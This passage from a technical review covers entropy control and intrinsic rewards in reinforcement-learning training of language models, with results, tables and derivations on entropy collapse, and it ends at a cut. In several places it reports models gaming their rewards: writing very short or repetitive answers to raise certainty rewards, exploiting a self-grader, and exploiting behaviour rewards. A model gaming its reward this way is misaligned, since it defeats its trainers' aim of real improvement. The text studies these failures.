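The last four runs ended at nearly the same entropy, but their average accuracy differed by up to 2.6 points, and none beat GRPO by more than 0.7 points. Although their entropy may have differed earlier in training, how a method preserves entropy seems to matter more for average accuracy than how much it preserves.

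The evidence that higher entropy helps is stronger for pass@64, where all four runs beat GRPO. But GRPO with one update per batch reached 74.4% without any entropy method, matching KL-Cov and trailing only Clip-Cov. That run's entropy was 0.118 nats, higher than with four updates, so higher entropy could still explain its score.

Xu and colleagues' results are harder to explain that way, because entropy collapsed almost to zero whether they used one update or eight. The next table gives their average accuracy over six benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the unweighted mean of pass@32 over the four benchmarks where they report it.

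| Method | Average accuracy | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates | 45.5% | 71.1% |
| GRPO, one update | 50.1% | 72.7% |
| Fixed bonus, α = 0.01 | 47.8% | 66.6% |
| Clip-Higher | 49.8% | 70.7% |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7% | 72.4% |
| KL-Cov | 50.5% | 72.4% |
| OPEFO | 52.4% | 73.9% |

Although its entropy collapsed, GRPO with one update did better than the fixed bonus and Clip-Higher on both measures and roughly matched Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. Only OPEFO did clearly better. The one-update runs used a higher learning rate, which may have helped. But if eight-update GRPO had been the only baseline, every method in the table would have looked like a success for entropy control, at least on average accuracy.

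Many of the reported differences are also too small to trust. In the same experiments, the fixed bonus scored 46.9% at pass@8 on AIME 2024 but 43.9% at pass@16. More attempts can't reduce the true chance of solving a problem at least once, so sampling error must account for the drop. Cao and colleagues report a similar drop for their untrained model on AIME 2025, from 33.3% at 16 attempts to 30.0% at 32. A lead of one or two points on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one method is better. Xu and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint using the test benchmarks, which raises every score and favours methods whose scores fluctuate most.

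Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct test by varying the strength of a single method, PAPO. They found that both too little and too much entropy hurt learning, at least with this method. When PAPO protected entropy more strongly, reward rose more slowly and ended lower. When it favoured entropy-lowering updates, reward rose quickly, but then entropy collapsed and progress weakened. A moderate setting let entropy decline and then partly recover, and it ended with a competitive reward.

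## Entropy monitoring in open training recipes

Developers who publish their training recipes mostly use policy entropy to judge whether a run is still exploring and whether it is stable. They don't agree on a healthy value, and some don't give one.

### A healthy range without numbers

*DAPO*, a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua, monitors four curves while training Qwen2.5-32B: response length, reward, entropy and the average probability of the generated tokens. It advises keeping entropy in an appropriate range but doesn't give the limits. The model stops exploring when entropy is too low, and often produces gibberish and repetition when it is too high. In the paper's later experiments, a slow rise in entropy accompanied better performance.

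The team raised the upper clipping limit when entropy fell too fast and changed how they averaged the loss when it rose too fast. The original GRPO loss first averages over the tokens in each response, so a token in a long response counts for less than one in a short response. Long, repetitive responses therefore received too little penalty, and both entropy and response length grew. The team switched to a single average over all tokens in the batch, which made training more stable.

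Entropy control was a small part of DAPO's improvement. As the team added its techniques one by one, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 50%. The higher clipping limit added 2 points and the new averaging added 1, while dynamic sampling, which replaces prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong, added 8. These gains might have been different if the team had added the techniques in another order.

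*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a recipe for prolonged training, uses the separate clipping limits and dynamic sampling from DAPO. It reports that the higher upper limit helped retain entropy.

### A floor of 0.2 nats

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, set an entropy floor of 0.2 nats when training 7B and 32B models that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The adaptive bonus described in the previous section switches on when entropy falls below this floor. Its coefficient starts at zero and changes by 0.005 per step.

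They chose an adaptive coefficient because fixed ones behaved unpredictably. When training started from a partly trained 7B model, a coefficient of 0.0001 let entropy collapse, while 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01 all eventually made entropy rise sharply and ruined the model. Yet in an earlier experiment, 0.005 had given better test results than 0.001. With the coefficient fixed at 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one maths dataset and rose steadily on another.

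The smallest bonus the adaptive rule can apply is 0.005, one of the values that ruined the model when held constant. It is probably harmless here because it switches off as soon as entropy rises back above the floor. In the 7B maths model, entropy generally stayed above 0.2 throughout training while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept improving.

The controller became unstable with four weight updates per batch, so He and colleagues recommend it only for one or two updates per batch. They suspect that the bonus raises the probability of many unintended tokens because it covers the whole vocabulary, the same problem as in the earlier example with 150,000 tokens.

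They also tried to prevent entropy collapse. In their baseline, they made one update from each batch of 64 prompts, and entropy declined gradually. When they split the batch into two or four parts, or trained on it two or four times, entropy dropped to very small values within a few steps and test accuracy stopped improving consistently. Single updates on 32 or 16 prompts produced no early collapse, so they attribute the collapse to outdated samples rather than smaller batches. They made only one update per batch when training their final general-purpose models for this reason.

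Xu and colleagues, by contrast, saw entropy collapse even with a single update. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which may explain the difference.

With one update per batch, the entropy floor may add little. The 7B baseline had no entropy bonus but performed about as well as the released 7B model.

| Benchmark | Baseline, no entropy bonus | Released Skywork-OR1-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2% | 70.2% |
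| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 54.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.5% | 47.6% |

The two models also differed in other parts of their training. With four updates per batch, where entropy did collapse, the adaptive bonus raised test performance.

### Targets and responses compared

Jin and colleagues set the same kind of floor at the model's starting entropy, which they measured on its responses to 1,000 random training prompts. Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) documents smaller projects that ran on one or a few GPUs. Verma recommends comparing entropy only between similar runs, not against a universal threshold.

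| Recipe | Model | Entropy target | Response | Other metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B | No number, but a slow rise is preferred | Higher upper clipping limit if entropy falls, loss averaged over all tokens if it rises | Reward, response length, mean token probability, validation accuracy |
| He and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7B and 32B | At least 0.2 nats | Adaptive bonus, one or two updates per batch | Training accuracy, response length, share of truncated responses |
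| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | At least 0.3657 nats, the starting value | Adaptive bonus | Reward, avg@64, pass@64 |
| Verma, search agent | Qwen3-4B | A stable band within the same family of runs | Clip-Cov with a higher upper clipping limit | Spread of rewards within a group, response length, turns per question |

None of the first three recipes in the table uses a penalty for drifting from a reference model. He and colleagues dropped theirs after a test in the second stage of training, in which a coefficient of 0.001 pulled the model back towards the reference and accuracy on AIME 2024 improved little. Verma recommends a coefficient of at least 0.001 when a model keeps drifting from the reference while its held-out scores fall. The advice may differ because Verma's agents were often rewarded for behaviour as well as for correct answers, and models can exploit behaviour rewards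 more easily.

### Why entropy values don't transfer between recipes

Verma's search agent started training with an entropy of about 0.188 nats, already below the Skywork-OR1 floor of 0.2. Under that rule, the bonus would have been active almost from the beginning. But the two values aren't directly comparable. One reason is that a recipe can calculate each token's entropy in two ways:

```
p    = softmax(logits / T)            # T is the temperature
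H[t] = -sum(p * log(p))               # entropy over the full vocabulary
S[t] = -log(p[token drawn at t])      # estimate from the sampled token
```

The full-vocabulary version uses the probability of every possible next token, while the sampled estimate uses only the probability of the token the model drew. The two agree on average if the tokens come from the same distribution that supplies the probabilities, and the sampled estimate's random error shrinks as the number of tokens grows.

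A difference in temperature doesn't average out. Suppose the probabilities in the earlier colour example (0.7, 0.2 and 0.1) come from a model at a temperature of 1. The table shows three readings of that same model.

| Method | Reading |
|---|---|
| Full vocabulary, temperature 1 | 0.80 nats |
| Full vocabulary, temperature 0.6 | 0.48 nats |
| Tokens drawn at temperature 0.6, probabilities taken at temperature 1 | 0.56 nats |

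He and colleagues found that temperature had a strong effect in real training. When they sampled at 0.6 instead of 1, entropy was very low from the start on maths problems and quickly became low on coding problems. The weights are identical before the first update, so the lower starting value must come from how entropy was calculated or from the text that the model sampled. But the model trained at 0.6 also learned more slowly on AIME 2025, even though they tested both models at the same temperature.

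An entropy reading can double depending on whether it is averaged over tokens or over responses, as in the earlier example of 0.30 and 0.14 nats. Verma traces a mismatch in numbers between training frameworks to how they average the loss, and advises setting the averaging method explicitly. In a multi-turn agent, the average should also leave out retrieved documents, since the model didn't write them. Verma's short example code averages over every position it receives, so a user has to remove the document tokens first.

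Changes in response length can alter which tokens an average entropy reading covers, even within one run. During the first stage of Skywork-OR1 maths training, the average response on AIME 2024 shrank from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. Average entropy could then change because the model cut part of its reasoning, even if its certainty about the remaining tokens stayed the same.

The entropy reading also depends on which prompts it includes. *DAPO* leaves unanimous groups out of the training batch, as do He and colleagues. If they also leave these groups out of the entropy average, the reading doesn't cover prompts that always get the same wrong answer. The ScaleRL recipe measures entropy on a held-out validation set, which avoids this problem if the set stays fixed.

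The DAPO team, Jin and colleagues, and Verma all trained with verl, but they used different models, prompts and settings, so their entropy values aren't necessarily comparable. The verl documentation for Clip-Cov and KL-Cov also doesn't specify how the library averages entropy.

### A search agent that collapsed and then overshot

Verma's search agent is a useful example because the book also describes the failed versions. The agent answered questions by searching a fixed Wikipedia index over several turns. Training used LoRA, a technique that updates only a small set of added weights.

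Version 1 had no entropy control. Its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps, cutting the effective number of options per token from 1.21 to 1.07. With only 1.21 options at the start, the agent was nearly certain of most tokens even before training. Verma reports that the responses in each group became so similar that their rewards stopped differing and learning stalled. The run didn't crash, and its reward could still look acceptable.

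Verma logged the endpoints but interpolated the curve between them in the chart that compares the versions, so the chart can't show whether the fall was sudden or gradual. The book's preface dates the collapse to step 30, which better fits another of Verma's projects, a coding agent whose entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps.

In version 2, Verma added an entropy bonus, but it was so large that entropy exploded and the agent produced incoherent text. The smaller bonus in version 3 didn't solve the problem either, though the book gives two accounts of what happened. According to one table, the pressure towards collapse returned, while another shows entropy exploding more slowly, after a temporary peak in accuracy.

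Version 4 used Clip-Higher alone, which delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Version 5 combined a higher upper clipping limit with Clip-Cov. Entropy oscillated and seemed to settle at 0.73 nats, which Verma first called an equilibrium. By step 750 it was drifting towards 0.64, and Verma now described it as a slowly falling band. Entropy was still about nine times its final value in version 1.

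It isn't clear how much of this was due to Clip-Cov. Version 5 also had a reward that credited good search behaviour only when the answer was correct. In a separate run without Clip-Cov, entropy also stayed high, although accuracy fluctuated.

The evidence for better answers is also weak. Between steps 500 and 750, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on Natural Questions and 5.6 points on TriviaQA. But each test had only about 36 questions, so the model got roughly three more right on Natural Questions and two more on TriviaQA. TriviaQA accuracy at step 750 was 66.7% on the small test. Two later evaluations of version 5 on 500 questions gave 55.6% and 44.0%, and Verma hasn't resolved the difference between them.

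### Entropy alongside other metrics

Entropy can stay stable while a model learns nothing. Verma changed the coding agent's training over several versions to stop the collapse. In the third version, entropy was stable but reward declined. The sixth version stayed stable for 146 steps, but the model still didn't learn. Verma attributes this to tasks that were too hard for a 14B model.

A rising reward can also be misleading. When He and colleagues began training their 7B maths model, a length limit of 8,000 tokens cut off about 40% of its responses, and those responses scored zero. Average reward rose over the first 100 steps, mainly because fewer responses hit the limit. Accuracy among the finished responses fell sharply. The researchers discovered this by logging the share of truncated responses and the accuracy of the rest separately.

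They call the share of truncated responses the "clip ratio". Verma logs a similarly named metric, the clip fraction, which is the share of tokens that reach a PPO clipping limit. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, Verma treats a clip fraction near 1 as a sign that the probability ratios have become unreliable.

Response length helps identify the cause of a problem, but recipes can recommend opposite fixes. The DAPO team averaged the loss over all tokens to stop unhealthy growth in length. When responses grow longer without becoming more accurate, Verma recommends averaging within each response first, the method the DAPO team had moved away from. The right choice probably depends on whether long responses are mostly correct or mostly wrong. Averaging over all tokens gives long responses more influence, which strengthens both the penalty for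 wrong ones and the reinforcement of correct ones.

For agents, changes in behaviour may give an earlier warning than a drop in reward. In a set of failed search-agent runs, the number of turns per question spiked about 15 steps before reward fell. Verma suggests saving a checkpoint and intervening, for example by lowering the learning rate, when the number of turns exceeds 1.5 times its baseline. That threshold comes from those few runs and may not suit other agents.

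Developers still rely on problems with known answers to judge correctness. *DAPO* found that the final reward on training problems often had little correlation with validation accuracy. It used validation accuracy together with response length to decide whether a run was getting worse, and used entropy mainly to check whether the model was still exploring.

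## Rewarding a model for its own agreement or certainty

Correct answers are expensive to collect, and for some problems nobody has them. In 2025 several groups therefore trained models with intrinsic rewards, which are based on the agreement among a model's own answers or on its certainty. Accuracy often rose quickly, sometimes as much as with rewards based on correct answers, but it usually fell with longer training on large sets of problems.

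### Agreement and certainty

An agreement reward starts from N sampled responses to the same prompt. A program extracts the final answers, and

r(y) = 1 if the answer in y is the most common of the N answers, and 0 otherwise.

*TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which applies this majority reward to test questions without using their answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the same reward on ordinary training sets and called the method Self-Rewarded Training, or SRT.

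A certainty reward needs no extracted answer. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward low token entropy in a method called RENT. For a response of T tokens, with H(t) the entropy at token t,

r(y) = −(1/T) Σ H(t).

EM-RL, by Agarwal and colleagues, also includes this reward. Intuitor, by Zhao and colleagues, uses self-certainty, the average KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the model's. For one token and a vocabulary of V options, this is

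self-certainty = −ln V − (1/V) Σ ln p(v).

Entropy weights each ln p(v) by p(v), while self-certainty weights them all equally, so it depends mostly on how low the probabilities of the unlikely options are. For three options with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, entropy is 0.64 nats and self-certainty is 0.51. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001, entropy is slightly higher, at 0.70, but self-certainty more than triples to 1.67, even though two options are almost equally likely.

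### The early gains

Prabhudesai and colleagues compared RENT with TTRL and with a reward based only on whether the answer was in the expected format. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Benchmark | Before | Format reward only | RENT | TTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 92.9% |
| MATH500 | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% | 82.2% |
| AMC | 42.3% | 45.8% | 50.1% | 52.1% |
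| AIME 2024 | 11.0% | 13.9% | 27.0% | 17.2% |
| GPQA (science) | 34.2% | 35.7% | 36.8% | 36.1% |

The RENT experiments trained models on the test questions themselves, except on GSM8K, which has separate training questions. On GSM8K, the format reward did slightly better than RENT. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RENT raised accuracy on MATH500 from 65.2% to 82.7%, but the format reward alone achieved more than half of that gain, reaching 74.9%. Formatting explains little of RENT's gain on AIME 2024, though RENT's lead over TTRL there is only about three problems.

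SRT roughly doubled Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on three competition benchmarks that weren't in the training data. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on MATH or past AIME problems, SRT's best score matched the score from training with true answers. When they trained on the harder DAPO problems, its best score was about 75% of the score from training with true answers.

A model trained with TTRL can outperform the majority vote that supplies its reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a majority vote over 1,024 samples from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8% on AIME 2024. After TTRL, the model's single responses averaged 68.1%.

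### Why the most common answer wins

He and colleagues explain what intrinsic rewards do with an idealised version of the majority reward. Each update maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current model. Let π(y) be the current probability of response y and π*(y) its probability after the update. At the maximum, shifting a little probability between two responses can't help, so r(y) − β ln(π*(y)/π(y)) must be the same for every response. Rearranging gives

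π*(y) = π(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward is 1 for responses with the majority answer and 0 for all others, so the update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β).

With β = 1, that factor is 2.72. Suppose a model gives one answer to 7 × 8 in 60% of its responses and another in 40%. The table shows three updates, first with 56 as the majority answer and then with 54.

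| Updates | Share of the majority answer | Answer entropy | Accuracy if the majority is 56 | Accuracy if the majority is 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.67 nats | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 0.50 nats | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 92% | 0.29 nats | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 97% | 0.14 nats | 97% | 3% |

Agreement and entropy are identical in the two cases because the update doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

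Growth continues only because each update starts from the result of the last one, as with the reference resets in ProRL. A penalty always measured against the original model would stop the growth at 80%, but in practice such penalties are too weak for this limit to matter. With a coefficient of 0.005, a typical small value, the odds could grow by a factor of exp(200).

He and colleagues call the limit of this process a deterministic policy, but only the answer becomes certain. In their formula, responses that share the majority answer keep their relative probabilities, so the 32 wordings in the earlier four-token example would stay equally likely. The theorem therefore predicts that answer entropy will collapse, and something else must explain any further fall in token entropy.

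The link to token entropy is more direct for certainty rewards. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that maximising the negative-entropy reward is the same as minimising policy entropy. Assuming independent logits, they also use the covariance formula to show that rewarding self-certainty or the average log-probability of a response lowers entropy.

### Does the proof cover partial updates?

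Real training moves only part of the way to π* at each step. If p is the share of the majority answer and p* its value after a full update, He and colleagues write

next p = p + η (p* − p),

where η is the fraction of the distance covered. In the main text, their theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that p rises at every step. Those assumptions aren't enough. The sequence 0.60, 0.65, 0.675, 0.6875 and so on rises forever but never passes 0.70.

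The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption, that η never falls below some fixed positive minimum. That is enough for p to reach 1 in the limit, although one line of the proof overstates the speed. Writing a for exp(1/β), each update multiplies the remaining gap 1 − p by

1 − η (a − 1)p / (1 + (a − 1)p).

The appendix replaces the fraction with its largest value, (a − 1)/a, which makes the gap appear to close faster than it does. Using the starting value of p instead repairs the proof, since p only rises. With β = 1, a starting share of 0.6 and η of at least 0.1, the gap shrinks by at least 5% per update, and the majority answer's share reaches 99% within 71 updates.

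The minimum on η is an idealisation, because under the plain policy gradient with two answers and independent logits, η shrinks towards zero as the gap closes. The majority answer still approaches certainty, but more slowly than in the theorem. When He and colleagues trained on four single problems, progress didn't stall, and the majority answer rose from between 7% and 15% of the responses to at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

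The assumption of a stable majority is more doubtful, because it was checked with 1,024 samples per prompt but training normally used eight. In the 60/40 example, the less common answer wins a vote of eight about 29% of the time if ties are broken at random. A few such votes early in training could therefore change which answer becomes dominant.

The theorem also treats each prompt separately. If every AIME problem had converged on its own initial majority answer, Qwen2.5-Math-7B would have ended near 50.8%, but it reached 68.1%. The difference is a net gain of about five problems on which the majority was initially wrong. The most likely explanation is that training on other problems changed the answers to these, since the model uses the same weights for all of them.

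### Training on 17,000 problems

He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 DAPO problems with GRPO, using eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty or entropy bonus. At first, training with the majority reward matched or beat training with true answers on three benchmarks. Later, the majority reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Policy entropy dropped faster than it did in training with true answers.

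They tracked reward accuracy, the share of rollouts for which the vote reward equals the true reward. Suppose five of eight rollouts answer 54 to 7 × 8, two answer 56 and one answers 58. The vote wrongly rewards the five and wrongly withholds a reward from the two. Only the response of 58 gets the correct reward, so reward accuracy is one in eight. If the model then answers 54 every time, reward accuracy falls to zero.

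Changing the training settings moved the collapse but did not remove it:

- Splitting each batch of 64 prompts into 64 separate updates caused a collapse within 20 steps.
- With 32 rollouts per prompt, the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it did so within 220. With eight or fewer, it stayed stable for a full pass through the data.
- A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

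With more rollouts, the vote measures the model's preference more reliably, which speeds up sharpening whether or not that preference is correct. Even when He and colleagues combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

Other groups saw the same rise and fall. SRT's accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps on DAPO, then collapsed as its reward jumped. Zhang and colleagues found that most base models trained with certainty rewards improved for only about 20 steps on MATH, less than half a pass through the data, and eventually became worse than before training. Qwen2.5-Math was an exception and kept improving.

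Zhang and colleagues attribute the early gains mainly to better instruction following, including answer format, and only slightly to better reasoning. As training went on, words such as "but", "wait" and "because" became less frequent. These words often introduce a correction or another step of reasoning. The model's entropy tends to be high when it generates them, so an entropy penalty makes them less likely.

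In one set of experiments, models already trained to follow instructions gained little from certainty rewards. Prabhudesai and colleagues found gains in such models, but mostly by training on the test questions. The two results are compatible if certainty rewards help a model settle on answers to particular questions without improving its reasoning in general.

The groups disagree about the role of initial entropy. Zhang and colleagues argue that models with high entropy have more to gain. He and colleagues point out that base models start with higher entropy than fine-tuned versions yet collapse sooner. With the majority reward, reward accuracy in Qwen2.5-1.5B was close to zero by step 200, while a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs stayed above 80%. The two models also differ in reasoning ability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of entropy, but it does show that high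 initial entropy doesn't protect a model from collapse.

### Different rewards fail in different ways

He et al. compared five intrinsic rewards on the same model after tuning each one separately. Performance declined slowly with the majority-vote and self-certainty rewards, and neither led to collapse within one pass through the data.

Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers. If each token has a probability of 0.99, a response of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.90 and one of 100 tokens has 0.37, so shorter responses get a higher reward. Rewards that average over tokens, including negative token entropy, led to repetition. If a response of 100 tokens has a mean entropy of 0.3 nats, adding 200 repeated tokens with almost no entropy cuts the mean to 0.1, which raises the reward without changing the answer.

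After collapsing under SRT, the model instead wrote nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every prompt. Its token entropy was very high while its answer entropy was near zero, so a chart of token entropy alone could fail to show this kind of collapse.

### One problem at a time

To see whether intrinsic rewards correct mistakes, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 random MATH500 problems separately, with 100 passes per problem. The reward was the average log-probability of the response. They checked correctness with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

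In 22 runs, the answer stayed right or stayed wrong while the model became more certain of it. Correctness changed in only three others, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. The two corrections are consistent with the sharpening account, because greedy decoding can miss the answer with the highest total probability, and in both cases the response with the highest reward was usually correct during training.

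They then trained on six problems where the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. Each time, the model learned to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong, the same two that had already improved in the single-problem runs. Sharpening can therefore spread to other problems, but this test doesn't show that it usually helps them.

### Small datasets and test-time training

The collapse is much less likely with few training problems. In 600-step runs with the majority reward, He and colleagues found that models stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs at 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds. KL divergence from the original model reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. They therefore suggest that training on a small dataset changes the model's behaviour on those problems but has little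 effect elsewhere.

This would explain why test-time training tends to be stable. On the 40 problems of AMC 2023, both the majority reward and true accuracy rose and then levelled off. Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, although for nearly every problem the model ended up giving the same answer each time. They suspect that learning stops once the votes are unanimous, whereas a large dataset keeps supplying new problems that push the model towards giving one answer to all of them.

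A model can train stably while reinforcing wrong answers. He and colleagues also trained on 32 problems chosen because the model's initial majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on all 32 and agreement kept rising, yet scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved. In test-time training, the model trains on the problems the user wants solved, so it risks locking in wrong answers to them.

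### Better votes, fixed labels and easier prompts

A majority vote can be wrong because of sampling noise or because the model's most probable answer is itself wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate these two errors in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* and conclude that the second is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision. Their method is designed to address only the first error, by updating more cautiously when the vote seems sensitive to sampling. It matched or beat the strongest TTRL baseline in 24 of 30 comparisons.

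Other methods change how the vote becomes a reward. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that keeping only the winning answer discards what the samples show about minority answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when the consensus is strong, and using negative labels to rule out others. A strict threshold avoids reinforcing weak majorities, but it still rewards a wrong answer when most samples agree on it.

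Shafayat and colleagues tried fixing the labels before training, using votes from the original model. This made training much more stable and gave results comparable to SRT. The fixed labels differ from prompt to prompt, so a model can no longer earn full reward by giving the same answer to everything. The labels can still be wrong, in which case training reinforces the wrong answers.

Fixed rewards don't guarantee stability either. When He and colleagues made 1,024 updates from one set of rollouts with rewards fixed at the start, agreement reached 100% and accuracy on three benchmarks dropped to zero. Reusing the old rollouts probably caused the difference.

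Shafayat and colleagues also trained only on the easiest third of the DAPO problems. This delayed the collapse beyond three passes through the data, and performance came close to training on the full set with true answers. Selecting problems by the size of the majority worked as well as selecting them by true answers, presumably because large majorities were often right in this dataset. They also recommend stopping training early and using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. Holding out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, was enough to find a stopping point close to the best one on other benchmarks.

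### Rewarding rare answers

Another approach, used in EVOL-RL (Zhou et al., 2025), rewards novelty as well as agreement. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calculates how strong the novelty reward must be to prevent collapse. Its version adds a bonus of −c ln(n/G) for an answer that appears n times among G rollouts.

Near collapse, G − 1 rollouts give the leading answer and one gives another. The leading answer earns 1 for winning the vote, plus a bonus of −c ln((G − 1)/G). The other earns only its bonus, c ln G. The rare answer therefore scores higher if

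c > 1 / ln(G − 1),

which is 0.51 for eight rollouts. This assumes that the bonus enters the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If it enters afterwards, the required coefficient is about two to three times higher.

They tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the initial majority was wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, the model settled on one answer within 200 steps for between 66% and 79% of the problems where it hadn't already done so. A bonus with a coefficient of 0.6 reduced that share to at most 2% when it was added before the division, but didn't prevent the collapse when it was added afterward.

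| Model | pass@1 | pass@32 | Best of 32, chosen by a separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4% | – | 60.3% |
| Majority reward | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Majority reward and bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept more correct answers among the samples but lost nearly all the gain in pass@1. When a separate reward model chose the best of 32 responses, the untrained model did better than both trained ones. Hwang and Hwang note that methods reporting higher pass@1 than TTRL use settings where TTRL improves accuracy. On the problems Hwang and Hwang used, TTRL did not improve the accuracy of the majority vote.

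A bonus of this kind can't correct a wrong majority in the single-prompt model. It applies the same rule to every answer, so two answers with equal probability receive equal updates and stay equal. One answer can never overtake another, because their probabilities would first have to become equal. Entropy bonuses on the answer distribution have the same limitation.

### Checks outside the model

Information from outside the model can break this symmetry. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes in every round, and adds an external tool check before the consensus becomes a reward. A calculator would reject 54 as the answer to 7 × 8 no matter how many rollouts gave it or how confident the model became.

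He and colleagues tested a weaker form of checking, in which the model grades its own solutions. They used Countdown, a task where the model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Solving a puzzle requires a search, but checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. Self-grading produced higher accuracy than a certainty reward in both Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, when the models began to exploit the grader, then recovered and stayed above 50%.

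They classify self-grading as an external reward because checking is easier than solving. But the grade still comes from the model itself, so the method depends on how well the model can check. Training failed for Qwen3-1.7B-Base with one of two grading prompts. The instruction-tuned version succeeded with both, improving from just over 60% to more than 80%. Countdown is an unusually favourable test, and these results may not carry over to tasks where errors are hard to spot.

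### The Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues also use the timing of the collapse to judge which models are worth training with true answers. Their Model Collapse Step is the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% during training with the majority reward. A later collapse suggests that the model's confident answers are more often correct, so the model should gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning.

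The test covered seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Models that took longer to collapse gained more on AIME 2024 from training with true answers, and the time to collapse predicted those gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1. The test used deliberately unstable settings to save time. With these settings, it required 1.19 billion tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.66 billion for full training runs.

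Under these settings, three models collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and the other four between steps 112 and 195. The measure clearly separates the two groups, but seven models are too few to show that it reliably ranks similar models.

He et al. also claim that the test works without true answers. Training with the majority reward doesn't need them, but the paper defines the Model Collapse Step using reward accuracy, which compares every vote with the true reward, so finding that step requires an answer key.

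## Repeated fine-tuning on a model's own answers

A model that trains on its own answers, with no reward and no filter, should on average stay the same. Suppose the model samples a response y with probability p(y), and fine-tuning then raises ln p(y). The average gradient over all the responses it could have sampled is

Σ p(y) ∇ ln p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The first step holds because ∇ ln p(y) = ∇p(y) / p(y), and the last because the probabilities always add up to 1. But when Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) ran a loop of this kind in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, the model's entropy fell by 60% in four rounds, so something in ordinary training must violate the argument's assumptions.

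This result no longer holds if the responses are filtered. If fine-tuning uses only the responses in some fixed set, and P is the total probability of that set, the same calculation gives an average gradient of ∇ ln P. Training then raises the set's total probability, whether a correctness check or a majority vote selected it.

### Narrowing by chance

Without a filter, the gradient is zero only on average, and each particular sample still pushes the model in some direction. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, calculate the effect for a very simple loop. It draws N answers from the current distribution and uses their frequencies as the next distribution. They measure diversity as

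V = 1 − Σ q²,

where q is the probability of each answer. V is the chance that two independently sampled answers differ. After one round, its expected value is (1 − 1/N) V.

In the earlier 60/40 example, with 56 as the majority answer to 7 × 8 and 54 as the other, the diversity V is 0.48. With eight answers per round, the expected diversity falls to 0.42 after one round and 0.25 after five. The expected share of 56, and therefore the average accuracy, stays at 60% throughout. Eventually the model gives only one answer, which is 56 in 60% of runs and 54 in 40%, and it is certain of that answer whether or not it is correct.

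The loss is tiny when N is large. With 3,000 answers, each round removes 0.03% of the current diversity. The loss also shrinks as the distribution narrows, so Zenil and colleagues reject the stronger claim that every round removes a fixed amount of entropy.

A gradient step has a similar effect. If the same 60/40 model has the gap between its two logits as its only parameter and is trained on one sampled answer with a step size of 0.5, its entropy falls from 0.673 to 0.666 nats, averaged over the two answers it might draw. A second step on the same answer lowers entropy to 0.649, while a second step on a separately sampled answer lowers it only to 0.661. Over both steps, repeating the answer lowers entropy about twice as much, because two separate samples can differ and push the logit gap in opposite directions.

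### What sharpened the model in practice

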